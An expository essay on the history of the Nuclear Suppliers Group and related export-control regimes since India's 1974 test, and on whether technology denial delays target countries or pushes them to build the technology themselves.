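# Technology denial after 1974: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, related export controls, and whether they pushed countries to build their own

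## Nuclear supply, export controls and the question of what denial does

Technology denial is when suppliers refuse to sell goods, materials or know-how to a country in order to prevent or slow its development of a capability. Nuclear exporters were among the first to organise it internationally. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, the main exporters began meeting in London to agree on which exports to restrict, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Similar arrangements later covered missiles, chemicals and dual-use items, which have both industrial and weapons uses. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips, which train and run AI models.

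Many people, especially in countries that have been refused nuclear technology, believe that such refusals backfire because a country that cannot buy a technology learns to make it. Testing that view requires knowing what nuclear suppliers sell, what the law already obliged them to withhold, and what would count as evidence.

### From ore to fuel, and from fuel to weapons material

Before uranium can fuel most reactors, it goes through mining and milling, conversion, enrichment and fuel fabrication, according to World Nuclear News' *A guide*. Conversion turns the purified uranium into a gas. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits readily and so sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, according to *What is the Nuclear Fuel Cycle?*, a primer from the Danish Institute for International Studies. Fabrication turns the enriched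 uranium into fuel assemblies, which typically spend about three years in a reactor. The operator can then store the used fuel as waste or reprocess it, chemically separating the material that is still usable.

Two of these stages worry governments far more than the reactors do. The usual figures for enrichment are 3–5% uranium-235 for ordinary power reactors and 85–90% for weapons, according to *Conditional Nuclear Power* from This is Beirut. The same equipment can produce both, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* points out, and the gap in effort is narrower than the percentages suggest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 (leaving losses aside), so most of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power station.

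Reprocessing raises the same problem as enrichment. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as it burns, and a plant that separates it for reuse in reactors also produces material for bombs. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021), the hardest step for a country seeking a weapon is collecting enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Suppliers therefore guard enrichment and reprocessing technology more closely than anything else they sell.

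Heavy water lets a country without an enrichment plant have nuclear power. Most reactors need a substance that slows down neutrons, the particles that carry the chain reaction from one atom to the next. Ordinary water does this but also absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be slightly enriched to make up the loss. Heavy water, made with deuterium (a heavier form of hydrogen), absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. The country then depends on a supply of heavy water, which is hard to make in quantity and which suppliers can also withhold. A heavy-water reactor's used fuel contains plutonium, as other reactors' used fuel does.

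The same organisation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) argues that a country that only wants electricity does not need its own enrichment or reprocessing plant. The world has more enrichment capacity than its reactors need, a small programme can buy fuel for less than the billions a plant costs, and burying used fuel is cheaper than reprocessing it. The argument is sound as long as suppliers keep selling. A government that fears being cut off has a reason to build a plant at a loss, and the plant gives it a weapons option even if it did not want one. Outsiders cannot tell from the plant itself whether the government built it to secure fuel or to be able to make weapons.

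### What the treaty required, and what it left open

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the legal background to nuclear supply and export controls. Its text, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member renounces nuclear explosives and accepts safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information.

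The gaps in this bargain explain much of what suppliers did later. One gap is that governments could stay out. The treaty had fewer than 60 members when it entered into force in 1970, and France and China joined only in 1992 (Sood 2018, *India and non-proliferation export control regimes*). India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside.

The treaty's export rule also had gaps. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Suppliers could read this as requiring safeguards only on what they sold, so a buyer outside the treaty could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it had built itself. Full-scope safeguards close that gap by making the sale conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. Sood dates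 the first proposal for them to 1977 and the NSG's adoption to 1992. Article III also does not cover the ordinary pumps, valves and machine tools that a nuclear plant needs, because they are not "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material.

Treaty members may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under inspection, and Article X lets them leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. A state could in principle build the whole fuel cycle lawfully and then withdraw. Article V also promises members without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, though other states would have to supply the devices. India, which had stayed out of the treaty, described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion.

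Safeguards also have limits. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had concluded comprehensive agreements by May 2023, which cover all nuclear material in a country. The item-specific agreements in force in India, Pakistan and Israel cover only the material and facilities they list. Under either kind, inspectors can verify what a government declares much more easily than they can find what it hides. An Additional Protocol gives them better means to look for undeclared activity, but it is voluntary; the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 143 in force as of October 2024.

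For governments that wanted tighter rules, an informal agreement among a handful of exporters was much easier to reach than an amendment to the treaty. An amendment needs a majority of all members that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and even the periodic review conferences often fail to agree on anything. The 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, as those of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026).

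### The claim, in its stronger and weaker forms

In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Goswami argues that, in general, the main effect of denial may be to split world markets and speed up the creation of alternatives, leaving the target stronger in the long run. He allows that denial can work when several countries jointly control a supply chain and the target has neither the skill to adapt nor other partners. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Mueller similarly argues that American controls on AI chips push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so build up a rival.

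People who ran India's nuclear programme have often made a more qualified claim. A veteran's account in The Week, *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds* (2024), states that denial "disrupted and considerably delayed" nuclear power in India but also strengthened the pursuit of self-reliance. Anil Kakodkar, while head of the country's atomic energy department, praised Indian engineers in a speech that Rediff reported for succeeding "in spite of the external embargo". Public debate easily confuses this with the claim that they succeeded because of the embargo.

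The veteran's sentence is less paradoxical than it looks because it concerns two capabilities. One is having a technology at all, such as electricity from reactors. The other is indigenous capability, the ability to make and run the technology without foreign suppliers. In an invented example, a country with open supply runs imported reactors from year 5 and builds its own from year 25. Under denial, it has no reactor until year 12, when its first home-built one starts. Denial has then delayed nuclear electricity by seven years and brought forward the home-built reactor by thirteen. But it could equally have delayed both, if engineers who had never worked on an imported plant needed until year 30 to build one. The claim that denial "accelerated the programme" is therefore ambiguous unless the capability is specified.

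### Five things a refusal can do

*Delay* means the capability arrives later than it would have with open supply. *Higher cost* means the target spends more money or skilled labour on the same result. The two partly trade off, since a rich and determined government can shorten the delay by spending more.

The claim is about *substitution*, in which home production replaces imports. Substitution is a matter of degree, since a "home-made" system may contain many foreign parts. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, mentions that South Africa still received clandestine foreign help even though it devised an enrichment method that relied less on imports.

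The target may instead *buy from someone else*, either a legal supplier outside the supplier group or a smuggler. Outside observers can easily mistake this for substitution, because the plant is on national soil and nationals run it. Even a leaky embargo makes buying harder and riskier. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller, may not get the quantities, servicing and spare parts it needs, may have to use costlier production methods, and risks exposing the whole programme if one deal is discovered.

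The last possibility is *abandonment*. The target gives up, or never starts.

A single country can show several of these effects at once. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Pakistan had to drop its effort to produce plutonium when outside help ended, but its enrichment programme continued with the help of theft, smuggling and the black market. Which effect dominates also depends on the item. The same study finds that export controls are most likely to work against nuclear weapons, because weapons material is so hard to make, and unlikely to work against biological weapons, because the basic equipment for making them is common in food processing and pharmaceuticals. Conclusions about reactors therefore may not hold for rocket engines or computer chips.

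### Why "they built it after we refused" proves little

Whether denial sped up a country's acquisition of a technology depends on when the country got it under denial and when it would have got it if suppliers had kept selling. The historical record contains only the first date, so any claim of acceleration includes a guess about the second, usually unstated.

A country's plan to build its own nuclear technology cannot be the result of a refusal that came later, although the refusal may have changed the plan's pace or budget. Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, had said that when nuclear power arrived, perhaps a couple of decades later, the country would not have to look abroad for its experts. The IAEA's *India's Atomic Energy Programme* treats this remark as the essence of the whole effort. It can also be hard to date the refusal. R. Chidambaram, one of the scientists behind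 the 1974 test, wrote in his memoir, which The Tribune quotes, that the restrictions put India on "a path of indigenisation". He added that they would have come without the test, because India had decided against signing the NPT.

A country denied technology might also have finished sooner with help. Foreign supply brings training, drawings and experience of running a working plant. Advocates of the backfire claim tend to overlook Sood's point that India's early cooperation projects with foreign partners built up its scientists and gave them the confidence to go on alone after 1974. On this reading, India was able to replace foreign supply because of the help it had received before the denial.

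A history of countries that built an enrichment plant under denial leaves out the programmes that were abandoned. Suppose ten governments want a plant and every supplier refuses. Five quietly drop the idea because they expected the refusal, three start and give up, and two finish. The history would cover only the two that finished, although the other eight ended up with nothing. Even the full count of two in ten is weak evidence of what the refusals did, because their effect depends on how many of ten similar governments would have finished with suppliers' help.

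Political scientists know this problem from the study of sanctions, which punish a country, whereas denial only withholds something from it. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, objected that earlier work had looked only at sanctions that governments imposed. He modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success and found the two linked. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions look less effective than they are, because the threat of them deters countries from starting weapons programmes, while the sanctions that are imposed fall on governments already committed to continuing. The same reasoning should apply to denial, at least where a government can foresee the refusal.

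Selection effects can also make denial look more effective than it was. Governments drop nuclear projects because money runs out, a regime changes, or relations with a neighbour improve, and a supporter of export controls can always credit the controls instead. The Office of Technology Assessment says that denial "probably helped slow" the Argentine and Brazilian programmes until both countries were ready to join the non-proliferation regime, but it considers the cost and delay that controls impose "probably impossible to quantify".

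### What could push either way

There are plausible reasons to expect denial to help a domestic industry. Without imports, local producers have a guaranteed market even if their product is worse and more expensive. Goswami thinks China's huge domestic market gives its chipmakers support that most earlier targets of denial lacked. A refusal can also turn a technical project into a national cause with priority for money and talent. Sood writes that a group within India's nuclear establishment came to regard any talk of needing foreign technology as heresy. Engineers also learn from building each reactor or batch of chips how to make the next one better, and a country that buys finished goods mostly misses that experience.

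Denial also deprives a country of the know-how that drawings don't contain and that normally passes from a supplier's staff to the customer's. A producer confined to one country spreads its fixed costs over fewer units, and its slower output weakens the learning by doing that was supposed to help. Engineers who are reinventing a foreign pump are not designing something new. Goswami is confident in the long-run result but concedes that India's nuclear self-reliance took decades, was costly and drew resources away from other development goals.

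Denial can hold back a country's industry and encourage it at the same time. Kok, Yew and Ng reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (November 2026) that American curbs were slowing Chinese AI development and also pushing firms towards home-made chips. A government can also provide most of the encouragement itself, by closing its market, subsidising local producers and declaring a national mission while foreigners are still willing to sell. Mueller himself notes that Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, and launched a $47 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. If the target would have protected its industry anyway, foreign denial can be credited only with what it added.

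### The questions for each case

The cases differ in technology, period and politics, so the same five questions go to each of them:

1. What did suppliers deny, and how completely? A cancelled contract differs from a ban that every exporter observes.
2. What did the target already have, in plans, trained people and working plants, before the refusal?
3. How many years passed before a substitute worked? A first demonstration and routine operation can lie a decade apart, so it matters which of the two a source is dating.
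4. How good was the substitute, and which parts or materials still came from abroad?
5. What would probably have happened without the denial?

Nobody can answer the fifth question with certainty, but some evidence bears on it. A schedule that the target country published before the refusal shows what it expected to achieve with foreign supply, although nuclear and space agencies are habitually optimistic and may have missed a date for reasons other than the embargo. A similar country that kept its suppliers gives a rough comparison. When suppliers cut off one part of a programme but not another, the two parts can also be compared. Finally, if a government went straight back to importing once suppliers relented, it was probably not better off without the imports.

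## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the related regimes were formed

The plutonium in India's 1974 device came from a reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in the mid-1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had obtained both under agreements for peaceful cooperation, and it called the explosion peaceful. Hibbs (2024) writes in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that the Canadian agreement may have permitted such an explosion but the American one ruled it out. Four years before the test, the State Department told its embassy in India that developing a peaceful nuclear explosive would be "tantamount to development of nuclear weapons".

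A month after the test, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, discussed it with the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, who admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked what they should say to Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger seems to have had no answer. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes the record of their talk and covers the founding of the NSG from the American side. France has closed its nuclear files to researchers, so most of what historians know about French motives comes from American reports of what French officials said.

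### Controls under study before the test

On 25 March 1974, less than two months before India's test, a US interagency committee proposed talks with other suppliers about new limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology. It thought the Zangger Committee, the existing arrangement among exporters, covered too little and had too few members.

The Zangger Committee grew out of the NPT's export rule, which requires safeguards on equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not define the phrase. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger as chair, to agree on a definition. According to the committee's paper, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), they reached agreement in 1972, and the IAEA published the result in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list, because exporting an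 item on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT had to promise not to use the item for explosives, accept inspection of it and of the material it produced, and impose the same conditions if it resold the item. Each member told the IAEA that it would apply the rules through its own export laws, without a treaty among the members.

The American committee's first complaint was that the list covered hardware but not technology, such as designs and operating know-how, because Article III of the treaty mentions only material and equipment. A country that acquires the design of a plant can build the plant itself, so no exported equipment would be subject to safeguards. The second complaint was that France, which had refused to sign the NPT, was outside the Zangger Committee. Other exporters might stop observing the list if they expected France to sell the same goods without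 safeguards.

This chronology gives some support to the view of the Indian weapons scientist R. Chidambaram that the restrictions would have come even without the test. But the committee had only proposed talks, and in June 1974 Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, was dismayed at how much high-level support non-proliferation had lost under President Nixon. On 3 June, sixteen days after the explosion, Kissinger signed a directive for consultations with suppliers. Without the test, the March proposal could easily have had no result.

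### A small meeting, and the terms for France

Kissinger had been dismissive of the NPT and took up the new effort with some reluctance. At a staff meeting in August 1974, he said he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", over problems that ought to worry other countries more. He reasoned that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States. He wanted other suppliers to share the work. His advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the discreet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree.

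The Soviet Union was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it had co-sponsored the NPT and followed non-proliferation norms. American officials did not know how it would react to being the only communist state in a group of American allies. They could reassure it that the group would grow and that Soviet allies could join later. In October 1974 they approached Moscow with a short paper proposing that suppliers require safeguards on their nuclear exports and rule out "peaceful" explosives for states without nuclear weapons. Suppliers would also restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, favour multinational plants over national ones, and set stricter terms in regions where a sale might worsen a conflict. By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend.

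France was harder to persuade, and West Germany would take part only if all the key suppliers did. Kissinger's advisers thought France had three reasons to cooperate: new nuclear powers would dilute its own status, new enrichment plants would compete with the ones it was investing in, and it depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium. French diplomats replied that they did not want to "gang up" on countries outside the NPT or join a "cartel" of nuclear haves. They also feared the others would isolate them at a conference and make them look like a "renegade". Meanwhile, France was signing export contracts, probably with Pakistan and South Korea, and West Germany was preparing a sale to Brazil under safeguards the Americans considered too loose.

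The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, asked for three assurances, and Kissinger gave them in writing in April 1975, just before the first meeting in London. The group would decide by consensus, its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings would be confidential. French officials had predicted that the outcome would be "the least common denominator". George Vest, the State Department official who handled much of the negotiation, agreed that this was the nature of such talks.

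Because the group decided by consensus, its common rules could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept, although any government could be stricter on its own. The promise about existing contracts left governments to argue bilaterally over the French sale to Pakistan and the West German sale to Brazil. France had wanted to avoid the suspicion that the group was a cartel, but the group's secrecy made that suspicion more credible.

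### The defeat of full-scope safeguards

The group began with seven members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. They disagreed most over whether to require full-scope safeguards, under which a buyer must open its home-built plants to inspection as well as its imported ones.

At the September 1975 meeting, Canada, whose reactor India had used, argued strongly for the full-scope condition. France, which had not signed the NPT itself, objected that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on buyers that had not signed it either. It proposed instead that safeguards follow any material produced in an exported facility, and called this "the practical equivalent" of the Canadian proposal. The two proposals differed greatly for a country that could build its own plants, because under the French one, material that had never passed through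 an imported facility would stay free of inspection.

The narrower rule also gave some governments a reason to build their own plants even when suppliers were willing to sell. Imported plants were subject to inspection, unlike home-built ones, which mattered to any government that wanted to keep the option of making weapons. Some of the indigenous construction after 1974 may therefore owe more to the conditions attached to foreign supply than to suppliers' refusal to sell.

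The original American proposals had in substance included full-scope safeguards, but Kissinger would not risk driving France out of the group over them. Canada gave way. A British attempt at compromise satisfied nobody, and France would agree only to consider the matter in future. The United States had also wanted suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they sold, but the others agreed only to encourage this. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and so pressed for sales to go ahead.

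### The guidelines of 1975 and Vest's warning

In November 1975, the seven governments completed their guidelines, a set of "common policies" that each would carry out under its own law. A buyer had to protect the material and plants against theft, accept IAEA safeguards on anything from the trigger list, and promise not to use the supplies to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers agreed to show restraint in selling sensitive technology and weapons-usable material, and to consult one another about cases that might increase the risk of conflict.

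The group took over the Zangger Committee's list and added technology to it. The new list covered gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and the know-how needed to operate a centrifuge plant. It left out dual-use items, although the negotiators understood the problem these posed. They had reason to regret this by 1978–79, when British officials discovered that Pakistan's purchasing network was trying to buy inverters, the electrical devices that power centrifuges.

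Vest, an architect of the system, reported to Kissinger that the guidelines closed many of the loopholes in earlier supply agreements and put France and West Germany on record as restricting sensitive technology. He also warned that they would not prevent the "indigenous" development of nuclear capabilities outside safeguards. He therefore accepted from the start that a sufficiently capable country could get round the guidelines by building its own technology, but he did not suggest that they would cause any country to do so.

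### From seven members to a standstill

Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia joined in 1976, and Switzerland followed in 1977. The United States lobbied the enlarged group for a lasting restraint on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. France supported the idea, but West Germany was uncomfortable with it because of its contract with Brazil.

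When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, American diplomats reversed Kissinger's approach and pressed for full-scope safeguards. Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft. According to the archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), most delegations supported it but the French did not. West Germany also opposed it, according to American records. France, again worried about isolation, talked of withdrawing, arguing that the group had already achieved its objectives. The Americans persuaded it to stay, but the members could not agree on what to do next, and they stopped meeting after 1978.

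The members did decide to publish the guidelines. The Americans were reluctant, partly because the guidelines lacked the full-scope condition, but they wanted to dispel suspicion in developing countries that the group was a "secret cartel". In January 1978 the members sent the text to the IAEA, which issued it the following month as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978).

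The NSG's published rules were looser than their reputation suggests. As Hibbs points out, until 1992 they allowed members to sell reactors and other nuclear items to India and Pakistan as long as the goods themselves came under safeguards. When India or Pakistan met a flat refusal in those years, the reason was usually the policy of a particular government, most often Canada or the United States, rather than an NSG rule.

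### The American law of 1978

After failing to persuade the group to require full-scope safeguards, the United States soon made them a legal condition of its own nuclear exports. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which Carter signed in March 1978, applied this condition to every state that the NPT does not define as a nuclear-weapon state. That includes India, because its test came after the treaty's 1967 cut-off date.

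The condition also applied to customers who already had agreements with the United States, after a grace period of up to two years. The president could waive it on non-proliferation or security grounds, and Congress could overrule the waiver. The Act also required the government to renegotiate its existing agreements, in part to gain a say over whether customers could reprocess fuel that came from the United States or had passed through American reactors. It also provided for ending nuclear cooperation with any non-nuclear-weapon state, as defined by the treaty, that exploded a device from then on.

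Three years earlier, Kissinger had promised France that the suppliers' joint decisions would not affect signed contracts, but his promise did not bind Congress. A country that had bought an American power station expecting American fuel for the length of the agreement could now lose that fuel unless it opened all its other nuclear plants to inspection. India was in this position. Japan and several West European governments did not object to inspection but disliked the American claim to a say over their reprocessing.

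Congress had hoped to encourage other countries to rely on foreign fuel. The Act declared that the United States would be a reliable supplier to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, and called for faster licensing and international arrangements to guarantee fuel. Governments that already accepted full-scope inspection lost little by continuing to buy, but those that refused it had good reason to look for another supplier or make their own fuel. If any measure of the 1970s pushed countries towards self-reliance, it was more likely the Act than the London guidelines, because the Act threatened supplies on which customers already depended. Its restrictions were also long-lasting, with American law blocking civil nuclear cooperation with India until the two governments negotiated a new arrangement in the 2000s.

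### Iraq's purchases and the reforms of 1992

The NSG's own account, also in the NPT Briefing Book, describes the group as inactive from 1978 to 1991. But the guidelines stayed in force, and the United States kept asking individual members to block particular dual-use exports to countries such as Pakistan. At the 1990 NPT review conference, the committee on safeguards and exports recommended that suppliers require full-scope safeguards and coordinate their controls on items the treaty's export rule did not cover.

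The discovery, around the 1991 Gulf War, of how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had got brought the group back together. Iraq was a member of the NPT. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a large part of its effort had gone into buying dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build what it needed at home. Iraq was substituting its own equipment for equipment that suppliers would have refused to sell, but it still depended on imported parts and tools that they sold freely.

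In Warsaw in 1992, the members adopted a second set of guidelines, covering 67 categories of dual-use goods. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) explains how the two sets differ. Suppliers should provide trigger-list items only to buyers that meet fixed conditions. For dual-use items, which include certain valves, pumps and lasers, officials judge the risk of each sale. They consider whether the item suits its declared purpose, whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement, and whether the buyer's country controls its own exports. Entries on the dual-use list are narrow, so that a control on one advanced type of pump does not hold up trade in ordinary pumps.

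The members also agreed to notify one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and to consult the refusing government before approving the same sale. Otherwise, a buyer could go from country to country until one accepted its order.

The Warsaw meeting adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply to states without nuclear weapons, seventeen years after France had blocked the Canadian proposal. There were two exceptions. The condition did not apply to agreements or contracts made by 3 April 1992, in keeping with the principle France had insisted on in 1975, and a supplier could still provide what was essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. Russia later used both exceptions to justify selling nuclear fuel and equipment to India, and in 2004 China cited an earlier agreement to justify selling reactors to Pakistan. Other members protested that the documents cited contained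 no real supply commitments and that Russia had given too little evidence of a safety risk, but they could not stop either country.

Later changes dealt with gaps that Iraq had exposed. In 1994 the group agreed that a member should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, because a buyer's NPT membership might not be a sufficient guarantee. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" provision, which covers unlisted goods if the exporter's government has reason to think they are for a nuclear weapons programme. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment now carry further conditions, such as requiring the buyer to have accepted the wider inspections of an Additional Protocol.

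The group's rules were thus strictest from 1992 onwards, by which time Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil had all learned to enrich uranium. The NSG's full-scope condition and dual-use list therefore did not drive those programmes, though earlier and patchier refusals by individual governments may have played a part.

### Clubs for other technologies

The NSG had a much larger predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which governed East–West trade. The United States and its West European allies set it up in 1949, and Japan joined soon afterwards. CoCom had no founding treaty and met secretly in Paris. Its lists covered munitions, nuclear items and a wide range of industrial goods with military uses, including computers and machine tools. CoCom was meant to preserve a military and technological lead over the Soviet bloc and China, whereas the NSG is meant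 to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to any new country.

CoCom also controlled sales more strictly than the NSG does. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item to a target country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse. Governments approved many exceptions, and firms sometimes evaded the controls, but no later regime has given each member a formal say in the others' sales. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

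The Australia Group, like the NSG, was formed after a country used legitimate purchases to help make a weapon. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, and Iraq was found to have bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment through ordinary trade. Australia proposed that exporters harmonise their controls, and fifteen governments and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group's lists first covered chemicals that can be turned into weapons, then production equipment and, from the early 1990s, disease agents, toxins and the equipment for handling them. Members agree on the lists by consensus and license exports nationally, but they undertake to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving one that is essentially the same. Members discussed the proliferation risks of emerging technologies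 at the group's plenary in Paris in June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026).

In April 1987, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of common rules for exports of missile technology. The strictest rules cover complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages and engines above a certain size. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance is roughly what would matter strategically in a compact region. Members are to apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports of these items, and are not to export the factories that make them at all. They decide case by case on a second group of items, mainly components,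 materials and test equipment.

Satellite launch rockets use much the same technology as ballistic missiles, so the strict rules apply to them too. The MTCR's guidelines state that they are not meant to hinder national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. A country with a large launcher would find that condition hard to meet. As in the other regimes, members agree on rules and admit new members by consensus, and each government issues its own licences.

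CoCom's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments agreed on it in December 1995. It began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, which CoCom had been meant to keep at a disadvantage. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. Members agree on the control lists by consensus but cannot veto one another's exports. They report certain refusals, and a member can still approve a sale that another has refused, as long as it informs the rest afterwards. China is not a member, and the United States acted on its own when it began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022.

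These differences affect how effective one supplier's refusal is. CoCom could close off nearly all Western sources at once. Under the NSG, the MTCR and the Australia Group, a refusal puts pressure on other members to refuse too, but doesn't bind them. Under Wassenaar, even that pressure is weak. A buyer's chances of finding another seller have therefore depended on the technology, the decade and how badly the buyer wanted it.

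### Are the clubs cartels?

French diplomats foresaw the main objection to the NSG before the group existed. For three decades India regarded it as an unjust cartel, and nuclear officials in India and Pakistan saw the NPT as discrimination by rich countries with technology against poor ones without it. Similar complaints have come from outside South Asia. A Carnegie Endowment workshop report (2011) mentions concern that the group is "an exclusive club that undercuts states' rights to nuclear commerce". The Loop's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* notes that several African and Latin American countries have called for fairer access to civilian nuclear technology. NPT members have shared the worry too. In 1990 the review conference's committee asked the Zangger Committee to ensure that its rules did not hamper peaceful programmes in countries that had joined the treaty.

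In its published account, the group replies that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licences. It also points out that most members are large importers of nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. It says that few NPT members have ever been refused, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Reitmann adds that two United Nations reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade and development. In the same year, controls of all kinds covered 2% of the European Union's exports, and governments blocked 0.04%.

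The reply convincingly rebuts the charge that the NSG is a cartel in the economist's sense, a group of sellers who collude to restrict output or raise prices. Its founders were competing for reactor orders. They colluded over the conditions of sale, partly to stop buyers from playing them off against each other for the weakest safeguards, but left price and quantity to the market.

The trade figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover every kind of controlled export and every destination, whereas the complaint comes from a few countries about a few technologies. The 0.04% is also about a fiftieth of controlled trade, which is small but not negligible. A count of refusals also leaves out sales that never reached a licensing office because the exporter expected a refusal or the buyer did not bother to ask. The suppliers stated that refusals fell almost entirely on states with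 important facilities closed to inspectors. For countries like India before 2008, which fit that description, the statement amounts to an admission that the suppliers were deliberately denying them technology.

The critics have a better case on discrimination. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers can buy without meeting the full-scope condition. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) lists "a common, non-discriminatory standard" for transfers among its goals, but in 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the condition, which still applies to Pakistan. The guidelines and lists are public, but the group's meetings are confidential, as France had requested. Reitmann thinks this secrecy has contributed to misunderstanding of what the group does. Some members still resist greater openness.

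This history does not settle whether denial worked. A country that sees the rules as unjust may spend more on defying them and take more pride in doing so, and leaders who have already decided on a home-grown programme have good reason to blame a cartel for its cost.

### The group in 2025 and 2026

The NSG now has 48 member governments, against 39 in the Zangger Committee. China joined the NSG in 2004. Its members govern nuclear trade worth about $15 billion a year, by Hibbs's figure. In July 2025 they held their annual plenary in Cape Town, fifty years after the group's foundation. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), issued by South Africa's foreign ministry, welcomed growing adherence to the guidelines and mentioned no disagreements. Argentina has since taken over the chair. Tropepi (2026) spoke for the group at the NPT review conference in May 2026,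 in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*. He defended its work with the argument American officials used in 1974, that the treaty's export rule does not cover technology such as reactor designs.

The group continues to update its control lists. The changes agreed in 2025 included new temperature limits for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by letting it expand, and the IAEA published revised versions of both lists in April 2026. India and Pakistan applied for membership in 2016, and Jordan and Namibia applied later, but the group has made no decision on admitting anyone since 2018.

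The United States, Russia, France and Britain publicly support India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Switzerland and China as the main obstacles, and says their central argument is that India has not joined the NPT. China has been the most visible opponent. It said in 2019 that India must sign the treaty first, and it has insisted that any path for states outside the treaty also be open to Pakistan. India wants the group to judge it on its own record. If either India or Pakistan joined first, it could veto the other's membership.

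China is not the only obstacle. Hibbs reports that significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific do not want to admit either country now, although some of them officially support India in principle. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the MTCR, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, expecting this to help its case for joining the NSG. An official from one NSG government told Hibbs that India had been "difficult" in those groups.

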